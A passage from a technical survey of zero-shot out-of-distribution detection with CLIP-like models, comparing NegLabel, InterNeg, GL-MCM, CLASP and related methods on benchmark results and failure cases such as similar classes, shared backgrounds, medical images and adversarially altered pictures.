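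Splitting the added words into groups limits the damage from words that overlap with a class. If "sled dog" is on the list, it lowers the husky's score in only one group out of 100. Grouping also reduces the combined effect of many weak matches. Suppose a husky has a cosine of 0.30 with "husky" and 0.23 with each of 10,000 added words. Each added word contributes only $e^{-7} \approx 0.0009$ as much as "husky", but together they contribute nine times as much, so the score is 0.10. With 100 words per group, it is 0.92.

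On ImageNet-1k, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 25.40% and an AUROC of 94.21%, compared with 43.93% and 90.82% for MCM. Its performance depends heavily on some of its settings.

| Version of NegLabel | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Default | 25.40 |
| Random WordNet words instead of distant ones | 34.69 |
| 1,000 words | 36.14 |
| 50,000 words | 31.67 |
| Template "A photo of a {label}." | 36.78 |
| Candidates from English Wikipedia titles | 47.78 |

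Adding random words beats MCM by 9 points, and choosing distant words gains another 9. Changing the template matters slightly more than the selection rule, and NegLabel does worse than MCM when its words come from Wikipedia titles. All these figures come from the same four OOD sets, so the default settings may suit those sets unusually well. Summing over all the ID names makes little difference. Without groups, the sum gave an FPR95 of 28.19%, compared with 27.48% when only the largest term in the numerator was used.

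Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a long list with a simplified model. A picture "matches" a word if their cosine exceeds a fixed level. An ID picture matches each of the $M$ added words with probability $p_1$, an OOD picture with a higher probability $p_2$, and the matches are independent. The number of matches has mean $Mp$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$, where $p$ is $p_1$ or $p_2$. As $M$ grows, the gap between the two means grows faster than the spread, so counting matches separates the pictures better. With $p_1 = 1\%$ and $p_2 = 1.5\%$, for example, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures accepts about 52% of OOD pictures with 1,000 words but only 0.3% with 10,000.

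Real words are not independent, and a longer list has to include words closer to the class names, which may be why 50,000 words did worse than 10,000. The model also assumes that $p_2$ is greater than $p_1$. If the two are equal, the detector accepts 95% of OOD pictures no matter how many words it uses.

### Does the developer have to guess?

The oracle experiment depends on knowing the unknown classes, but NegLabel selects its added texts using only a dictionary and the names of the known classes. If the resulting list covers furniture along with almost everything else, the developer doesn't have to predict that the app will receive a sofa.

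The added words can still include the names of the OOD test classes. Xu and colleagues' examples of the words NegLabel selects for ImageNet-1k include plant names such as "Amauropelta", "genus lepidobotrys" and "dwarf golden chinkapin". The iNaturalist OOD pictures all show plants, and NegLabel's FPR95 on them was 1.91%, far below its 35.59% on Places and 43.56% on Textures. When the candidate words came from Wikipedia titles instead, the iNaturalist figure rose to 20.89%. Jiang and colleagues consider this overlap fair as long as the dictionary is large, since CLIP may have seen the test classes in pretraining. That seems reasonable for a detector that will be used on ordinary objects, but the low FPR95 on plants shouldn't be expected for things that WordNet covers poorly.

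The reply is weaker for classes close to the known ones. The selection rule removes words that resemble many class names, so for the dog app it would discard "wolf" along with "sled dog". The remaining words, such as fern names, probably fit a wolf no better than they fit a husky, which is the case where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are nearly equal.

Ye and colleagues ran both methods on the near and far sets of OpenOOD. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC.

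| ID set | OOD | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | far | 44.39 / 90.61 | 23.23 / 94.94 |
| ImageNet-1k | near | 84.17 / 69.22 | 69.27 / 75.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 73.27 / 79.66 | 59.66 / 79.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 91.01 / 70.53 | 77.54 / 71.90 |

Distant words help on near-OOD pictures, but NegLabel still accepts 69% of those pictures on ImageNet-1k. Its AUROC of 75.38% is about the same as the 76.02% that Wang and Xiao measured for MSP on an ordinary ResNet-50.

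In the CIFAR-100 row, distant words raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.4 points, to 71.90%. With the true OOD class names and a smaller CLIP model, Fort and colleagues had reached 94.68% on CIFAR-10, one of the two near-OOD sets in that row. This rough comparison suggests that the developer of the dog app can rely on dictionary words to detect sofas but should add "wolf", "coyote" and "fox" by hand. Jiang and colleagues also recommend adding likely OOD names when the developer knows them.

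### Text distance and image distance

NegLabel chooses words by comparing texts with texts, but the detector compares the chosen words with images. CLIP's training only compared images with texts, so a word can be far from "husky" in text space and still match photographs of huskies. "Harness" might be such a word, if many of the photographs show dogs pulling sleds.

Xu and colleagues call this an inconsistency and found ID pictures that NegLabel gets wrong because of it. One picture, of a triceratops, matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than its own class name. For others, no single added word matched best, but many weak matches together had a higher probability than the ID names.

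Their method, InterNeg, selects words with the help of ID pictures. It computes a class mean $\mu_k$ from 16 pictures of each class and keeps a candidate word with embedding $t$ only if

$$\cos(t, \mu_k) < \cos(t_k, \mu_k) \quad \text{for every class } k,$$

so that no class's pictures match the word better, on average, than they match their own name. It then ranks the remaining words by the sum of these differences over all classes and keeps the top 2,000. Since $\cos(t_k, \mu_k)$ doesn't depend on the candidate, this ranking simply prefers words with the lowest average cosine to the class means.

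Correcting the inconsistency with the new rule lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-1k only from 25.40% to 24.12%. The rule also requires ID pictures, although four per class were enough for good results. Xu and colleagues call the method zero-shot because it trains nothing on those pictures, but it isn't zero-shot in the sense used here.

Other recent work keeps the text comparison. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* criticises rules like NegLabel's for accepting words that belong with the ID classes, and corrects statistically for the resulting bias. *NegAS* (2026), which detects unknown objects within an image, has a language model propose candidates and keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the ID names. Taken literally, this rule checks a word only against the class it resembles least. If the label set contained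 "husky" and "truck", "sled dog" could pass because it is far from "truck".

### Learning the texts from test pictures

Most of InterNeg's improvement comes from a second step, which uses the unlabelled pictures that arrive during testing:

1. If a picture's score is below 0.35, treat it as OOD.
2. Convert the picture into a text embedding by the method that Mistretta and colleagues used for image retrieval.
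3. Discard this text if it matches any class mean better than the class's own name does.
4. Otherwise add it to the softmax and score the picture again. Keep at most 2,000 such texts.

This lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 24.12% to 14.04%. On near-OOD pictures, Xu and colleagues report an AUROC of 82.20% for InterNeg and 75.18% for NegLabel, but InterNeg still accepted 65.43% of those pictures.

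The procedure can reinforce its own mistakes. If a husky scores below 0.35, the method creates a text that closely fits that picture, then rescores the picture with it. Other huskies may match the text too. Step 3 should catch many of these cases, and it matters a lot. When Xu and colleagues filtered the new texts by their distance from the class names instead of the class means, FPR95 was 19.99%.

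TTL, described earlier, learns its texts from whole batches of test pictures. Ye and colleagues looked up the real words closest to the learned vectors and found "plants" and "wildflowers" for iNaturalist, and "landscape", "seascape" and "campsite" for SUN. These words suggest that TTL learns the general character of the OOD collection. A detector that learns to reject landscapes may also reject a beagle photographed in front of one.

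TTL also depends on the detector that provides its first guesses. The table shows AUROC for different starting detectors before and after adding TTL. FA is the detector with trained prompts from the earlier comparison, and MCM-Var and MCM-Entropy are deliberately weak scores.

| Starting detector | ID set | OOD pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | ImageNet-1k | usual four sets | 90.76 | 97.29 |
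| MaxLogit | ImageNet-1k | usual four sets | 83.92 | 91.52 |
| FA | ImageNet-1k | near | 77.97 | 83.33 |
| MCM-Var | ImageNet-1k | usual four sets | 73.80 | 74.29 |
| MCM | CIFAR-100 | near | 70.53 | 82.33 |
| MCM | ImageNet-1k | near | 69.22 | 56.30 |
| MCM-Entropy | ImageNet-1k | usual four sets | 68.64 | 58.60 |

TTL improved every detector that started above 70% AUROC and made both that started below it much worse. Seven cases are too few to establish a cutoff, and the size of the improvement doesn't closely follow the starting AUROC. The pattern still makes sense, because when too many of the first guesses are wrong, TTL learns texts that describe ID pictures and then uses them to reject more ID pictures.

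In the sixth row, the closest case to wolves in the dog app, TTL was barely better than chance and clearly worse than plain MCM. A developer can't detect this problem from unlabelled pictures alone, so before switching on test-time learning, they should check the starting detector on labelled pictures of the hardest OOD classes likely to appear in the app.

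## Inputs on which the scores fail

All the scores above assume that pictures of known classes lie closer to their nearest prototype than other pictures do. MCM also assumes that a picture of a known class matches one class name much better than the others. Several kinds of input break one or both assumptions.

### Similar classes

An image of a wolf matches the name "husky" almost as closely as an image of a husky does, so cosine similarity to the nearest prototype is weak evidence of whether an image is ID. Ming and colleagues tested such cases with ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. ImageNet-10 mimics the classes of CIFAR-10 with higher-resolution images, and includes a Swiss mountain dog, a horse and a container ship. For ImageNet-20, they used distances in WordNet to choose classes similar to those in ImageNet-10, such as a timber wolf, a zebra and a sailboat. The table gives FPR95 with each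 set in turn as ID.

| Method | ImageNet-10 as ID | ImageNet-20 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, zero-shot | 5.00 | 12.91 |
| MSP, fine-tuned CLIP | 9.38 | 12.51 |
| Mahalanobis, CLIP image features | 78.32 | 43.03 |

MCM roughly matches the fine-tuned classifier here without any training. Liang, Hou and colleagues reported 6.40% and 22.60% for MCM on the same two tests, so MCM's result on the second test is less certain than its result on the first.

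The test is also easier than the dog and wolf example suggests. ImageNet-20 includes a starfish and a steam locomotive, which don't closely resemble anything in ImageNet-10. The timber wolf is only one of its 20 classes. If the classes are equally large, a detector could accept every wolf, reject everything else in ImageNet-20, and still have an FPR95 of 5%.

Results are much worse on harder sets. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* tested MCM on ImageNet-1k with CLIP and two newer image–text models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. The figures are FPR95.

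| OOD set | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 88.7 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| NINCO (near) | 79.9 | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 43.7 | 30.8 | 28.5 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 31.9 | 30.5 | 28.0 |

Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, so MCM with CLIP is only slightly better than guessing on SSB-hard. Contamination with ImageNet objects explains part of this, since even an ideal detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% on that dataset. But NINCO contains no ImageNet objects, and MCM still accepts most of its images as in-distribution. The newer models do better, but not well enough for MCM to reject similar classes reliably.

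The same study proposes a remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG), which computes three quantities for each picture:

1. The original score, such as MCM.
2. The level, which is how well the best class name matches in absolute terms.
3. The sharpness, which is how far the best match stands above the average match.

The level and sharpness also include similar measurements on parts of the picture. CEG converts each quantity to a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled ID pictures and takes the lowest of the three:

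$$G(x) = \min\{U_{\text{score}}(x),\, U_{\text{level}}(x),\, U_{\text{sharpness}}(x)\}.$$

In the MCM section, a sofa scored almost as high as a clear husky. CEG would reject the sofa because its level of similarity is low. Over five ID tasks, CEG lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%.

Taking the minimum helped much less on classes similar to the known ones. With CLIP, FPR95 fell from 88.7% to 85.5% on SSB-hard and from 79.9% to 72.0% on NINCO. With SigLIP2, it rose from 79.2% to 82.3% on SSB-hard and from 65.8% to 70.3% on NINCO. A wolf can have a normal score, level and sharpness, in which case taking the minimum does not help. If the developer can foresee this problem, adding "wolf" to the list of names by hand, as the previous section described, addresses it more directly.

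### Shared backgrounds

A detector can also accept a picture because of its background. If most photographs of ducks show water, a classifier may learn to associate water with ducks, and the detector may then accept a picture of an empty lake. Waterbirds, a dataset made to study this problem, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its two classes are waterbird and landbird, and the background usually matches the class. Ming and colleagues used Waterbirds as the ID data and backgrounds without birds as the OOD data.

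| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, zero-shot | 5.87 | 98.36 |
| MSP, fine-tuned CLIP | 39.57 | 90.99 |
| Mahalanobis, CLIP image features | 2.21 | 99.55 |

Ming and colleagues attribute MSP's poor result to fine-tuning on pictures in which birds and backgrounds were linked. The zero-shot detector avoided this problem because its encoder was not fine-tuned.

The Mahalanobis detector did better than MCM on Waterbirds, although it did far worse than MCM on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. A likely reason is that Waterbirds has only two classes. With two class names, the MCM score at any temperature depends only on the difference between the image's cosines to the two names. A picture of an empty lake differs from the ID pictures because it has no bird. Both names refer to birds, so the missing bird lowers both cosines by similar amounts, and the subtraction removes most of that evidence.

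For example, a gull might have cosines of 0.29 with "waterbird" and 0.25 with "landbird", while an empty lake has 0.22 and 0.17. The gull has the larger maximum cosine, but MCM gives it 0.510 and the lake 0.512. Most of the real backgrounds must have had a smaller difference between their two cosines than the lake's 0.05, since MCM rejected about 94% of them.

The Mahalanobis detector uses the average of real bird pictures, so it keeps the features that all birds share. Both classes include some pictures with the "wrong" background, so background features vary within each class and count for less in the distance. The presence of a bird hardly varies, so a missing bird adds a lot to the distance. Estimating the means and covariance is also easier for two classes than for a thousand. If this explanation is right, the raw largest cosine should also do well on Waterbirds, which would be simple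 to test.

Features other than backgrounds can also be misleading. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adjusts class prototypes to reduce the influence of misleading features, and tests this method on several kinds, including some in combination. In one test, the classes are based on hair and the misleading feature is gender, so the OOD images show bald men.

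### Several objects in one picture

CLIP's ordinary image embedding describes the whole picture, which works best when one object dominates. The last layer computes this embedding as a weighted average over patches, and the weights don't depend on which classes are known. If a beagle's patches get only a tenth of the weight in a street scene, the rest of the average comes from cars and people, and MCM may reject the picture even though it plainly shows a known class.

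*GL-MCM* scores the patches separately. Instead of averaging them, it projects each patch into the space of the text embeddings, which gives a 14 × 14 grid of embeddings for CLIP-B/16. With $s_{i,k}$ for the cosine between patch $i$ and the name of class $k$, the local score is the best match anywhere in the picture:

$$S_{\text{local}}(x) = \max_{i,k} \frac{e^{s_{i,k}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_{i,j}/\tau}}, \qquad S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{local}}(x).$$

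Here $\lambda$ is a weight, not the detection threshold. The tests used $\lambda = 0.5$ for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates, and $\lambda = 1$ for MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC, which have busier photographs. Every ID photograph in those two sets contained objects of one known class along with at least one unknown object. The table shows average FPR95.

| ID set | MCM | Local score alone | GL-MCM |
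|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 73.96 | 65.30 | 62.21 |
| Pascal-VOC | 38.88 | 48.72 | 31.12 |
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74 | 73.59 | 35.25 |

The summed score beat both of its component scores on all three sets. The local score alone did badly on ImageNet because an object that fills the frame covers many patches, and each patch shows only a piece of it. On Pascal-VOC, lowering the softmax temperature from 1 to 0.01 raised FPR95 from 31.12% to 43.92%.

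Taking the maximum over 196 patches lets one patch that happens to resemble a known object raise the score of an otherwise unfamiliar picture. This may explain why, with MS-COCO as ID, FPR95 on Textures rose from 65.10% for MCM to 72.08% for GL-MCM. However, with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and ImageNet-1k as ID, FPR95 fell from 60.00% to 46.12%, so the weakness depends on the encoder.

GL-MCM is also slower than MCM, at 31.5 milliseconds per picture compared with 19.4. Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from text descriptions, took 87.4 milliseconds and had a slightly lower AUROC on MS-COCO (87.21% compared with 87.94%).

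All these results assume that a picture with both known and unknown objects counts as ID. *GL-MCM* defends this assumption with the example of ImageNet's "stretcher" class. Most pictures in that class also show people, so rejecting every picture that contains a person would make the class useless. Counting such mixed pictures as ID also makes sense for the dog app, whose user wants to know the breed even if the beagle is lying on a sofa.

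In other applications, it makes more sense to reject an input that contains both a known and an unknown class. If a chest X-ray shows one disease that is among the system's classes and another that isn't, accepting the scan could leave the second disease undetected. With thresholds that let through about the same number of OOD pictures, GL-MCM accepted 3,817 of the 5,000 mixed MS-COCO pictures, compared with 3,247 for MCM. Under this rule, the 570 extra acceptances would all be errors rather than an improvement.

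*GL-MCM* suggests that users choose a small $\lambda$ for pictures dominated by a known object and a large $\lambda$ for mixed ones. But adjusting $\lambda$ can't ensure that every picture containing an unknown object is rejected. Even setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary MCM, which accepted about two thirds of the mixed pictures. A system that must reject any unknown object needs to check the parts of a picture for unknown objects, whereas GL-MCM checks them for known ones.

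### Specialist pictures

Text prototypes work poorly for subjects that CLIP represents poorly. If satellite images don't clearly match any satellite-related name, the scores no longer separate them well from OOD images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* used EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, as ID and ordinary photographs as OOD. MCM had an FPR95 of 99.6% and an AUROC of 20.2%, so it usually ranked the photographs above the satellite images. The largest cosine had an FPR95 of 57.2%, and the energy score had one of 16.8%. Line drawings gave a similar pattern.

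The satellite images matched the satellite names better than the photographs did, but each satellite image matched all the names about equally. MCM discards this overall level of match, which is nearly all that energy at a temperature of 1 measures. CEG restored some of it and lowered MCM's FPR95 to 65.0%, but plain energy was still far better. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to unlabelled ID images had an FPR95 of 0% in a smaller version of the test.

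A detector that passes the easy test of telling satellite images from holiday photographs may still fail to recognise a new type of land. *COOkeD* (2025) found that zero-shot CLIP was very poor at detecting near-OOD images in unfamiliar domains. On textures, a small ResNet-18 trained on texture images did much better. To address this, the paper combines zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings and an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images.

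Medicine has its own image–text models, trained on medical pictures and descriptions. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* tested several of them on three kinds of shift:

- **Semantic shift.** The picture shows a condition outside the label set, such as glaucoma when the classes are "normal" and "diabetic retinopathy".
- **Covariate shift.** The condition is on the list but the type of image is different, such as a CT scan given to a system for X-rays.
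- **Far OOD.** The picture is an ordinary photograph from ImageNet.

Under the label-set definition, an image with a covariate shift is still in-distribution (ID). The medical study counts such an image as OOD because a system made for one type of scan may misread another. The table shows AUROC for the model that classified best in each field: FLAIR for retinal photographs, UniMed-CLIP for chest X-rays and QuiltNet for microscope images of lung tissue.

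| Model | Shift | Largest cosine | MCM | MCM, detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | semantic | 40.3 | 53.9 | 66.7 |
| FLAIR | covariate | 42.8 | 42.4 | 87.7 |
| FLAIR | ImageNet | 73.8 | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| UniMed-CLIP | semantic | 44.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 |
| UniMed-CLIP | covariate | 62.5 | 75.9 | 82.5 |
| UniMed-CLIP | ImageNet | 47.2 | 62.9 | 35.1 |
| QuiltNet | semantic | 60.9 | 55.9 | 63.0 |
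| QuiltNet | covariate | 38.1 | 39.8 | 37.5 |
| QuiltNet | ImageNet | 83.2 | 51.9 | 59.3 |

MCM was close to chance on new conditions in all three fields. FLAIR distinguished its two known classes with an AUROC of about 94%, so poor classification can't be the whole explanation. Each test had only two ID classes, so MCM again used only the difference between two cosines. A photograph of a car can match "normal" much better than "pneumonia" without resembling an X-ray. In the study, some of the models put nearly all natural photographs in one class with high confidence, which fits this account.

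The last column of the table shows the study's remedy, which adds descriptions at several levels of detail to the prompts, such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the appearance of the damage. This improved detection of new conditions in every field, by 7 to 17 points, but it made UniMed-CLIP much worse at rejecting ImageNet photographs and QuiltNet slightly worse on covariate shift. Combining the detailed prompts with fine-tuning on 50 pictures per class raised AUROC on new conditions to between 69.5% and 77.9%, which is still weak for a medical safeguard.

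### Information lost before the final score

MCM reduces a picture to the output of the encoder's last layer and then to a single number. Two pictures can therefore have the same best match but fit the other names quite differently, or differ in earlier layers. Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, keep more of this information. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled ID pictures and compute the cosine of every prompt with the image embedding at every layer.
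2. Start with the last layer. Rank the others by how much their cosines add to what the layers already ranked reveal about the picture.
3. Go down this ranking and keep layers as long as they contribute new variation that stays stable when some of the ID pictures are left out.
4. For each picture, store the cosines of all prompts at the selected layers, plus 32 numbers that summarise the image embeddings from those layers.
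5. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from this list to the average list for ID pictures. A large distance means OOD.

The method used only layers 3, 8 and 12 for tissue slides, and layers 4 and 12 for chest X-rays. With ten prompts and three layers, each picture has 30 cosines and 32 image features, or 62 numbers. Islam and colleagues call this zero-shot because it trains no model and needs no labels. But it needs ID pictures (1,815 for the tissue slides), so it isn't zero-shot in the stricter sense used here.

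The table gives AUROC with UniMed-CLIP. "Image features" is a Mahalanobis detector that ignores the prompts.

| Test | MCM | GL-MCM | Image features | CLASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, near-OOD | 47.25 | 47.53 | 80.48 | 87.54 |
| Chest X-rays, new findings | 54.18 | 54.46 | 62.00 | 65.40 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 78.43 | 81.18 | 99.97 | 99.89 |
| Brain scans with tumours | 38.90 | 40.40 | 51.60 | 99.97 |

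MCM can be expected to score near 50% on the tissue slides, because that test has only one ID class, which Islam and colleagues describe with ten synonymous prompts. MCM then measures whether a picture is much closer to one synonym than to the others, which has little to do with whether the picture is ID.

The comparison with image features is fairer and shows a smaller advantage, which depends on the model. With BioMedCLIP, another medical model, image features alone did better on the tissue slides (72.97% against 70.63%). An ablation with UniMed-CLIP gives clearer evidence for keeping all the cosines. Replacing them with the largest cosine at each layer lowered AUROC on the tissue slides from 87.54% to 79.75%. Ignoring the correlations between the 62 numbers lowered it to 80.16%. But keeping all the cosines made almost no difference on new findings in chest X-rays.

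New findings remain the hardest inputs for CLASP to detect. With the threshold set to catch 95% of them, it also wrongly flagged 87.83% of the ID scans. The nearly perfect result on brain scans may be partly due to the test's design, since the healthy scans came from one collection and the scans with tumours from another. A detector could do well on this test by responding to differences in scanning or processing, without detecting tumours. CLASP seems to be best at detecting images from a different source, which is useful in a hospital but is a different problem from detecting a new class.

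### Deliberately altered pictures

The scores also rely on similar-looking pictures having similar embeddings, which mostly remains true under ordinary noise. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* found that detectors with prompts for both ID and OOD classes were robust to common image noise but very sensitive to how the prompts were worded.

An attacker can deliberately alter pictures to fool the detector. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tested this on the CLIP detector of Fort and colleagues, which uses the names of both the ID and the OOD classes. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, very small changes to the OOD pictures cut AUROC from 94.68% to below 10%, which means that the altered OOD pictures scored higher than ID pictures in more than 90% of comparisons. CLIP was the least robust of the methods tested, which included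 MSP on a large pretrained vision transformer.

The experiment used one older detector and did not test MCM on its own. But MCM depends on the same image–text cosines, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to resist such changes. A high AUROC on ordinary test images does not show that a detector will work on altered ones.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that MCM and the methods that followed it mainly address OOD detection, and treats adversarial images as a separate problem. It proposes a detector for these images that examines the pattern of a model's responses to each one. A system that must handle deliberate attacks would need such a check alongside its OOD score.
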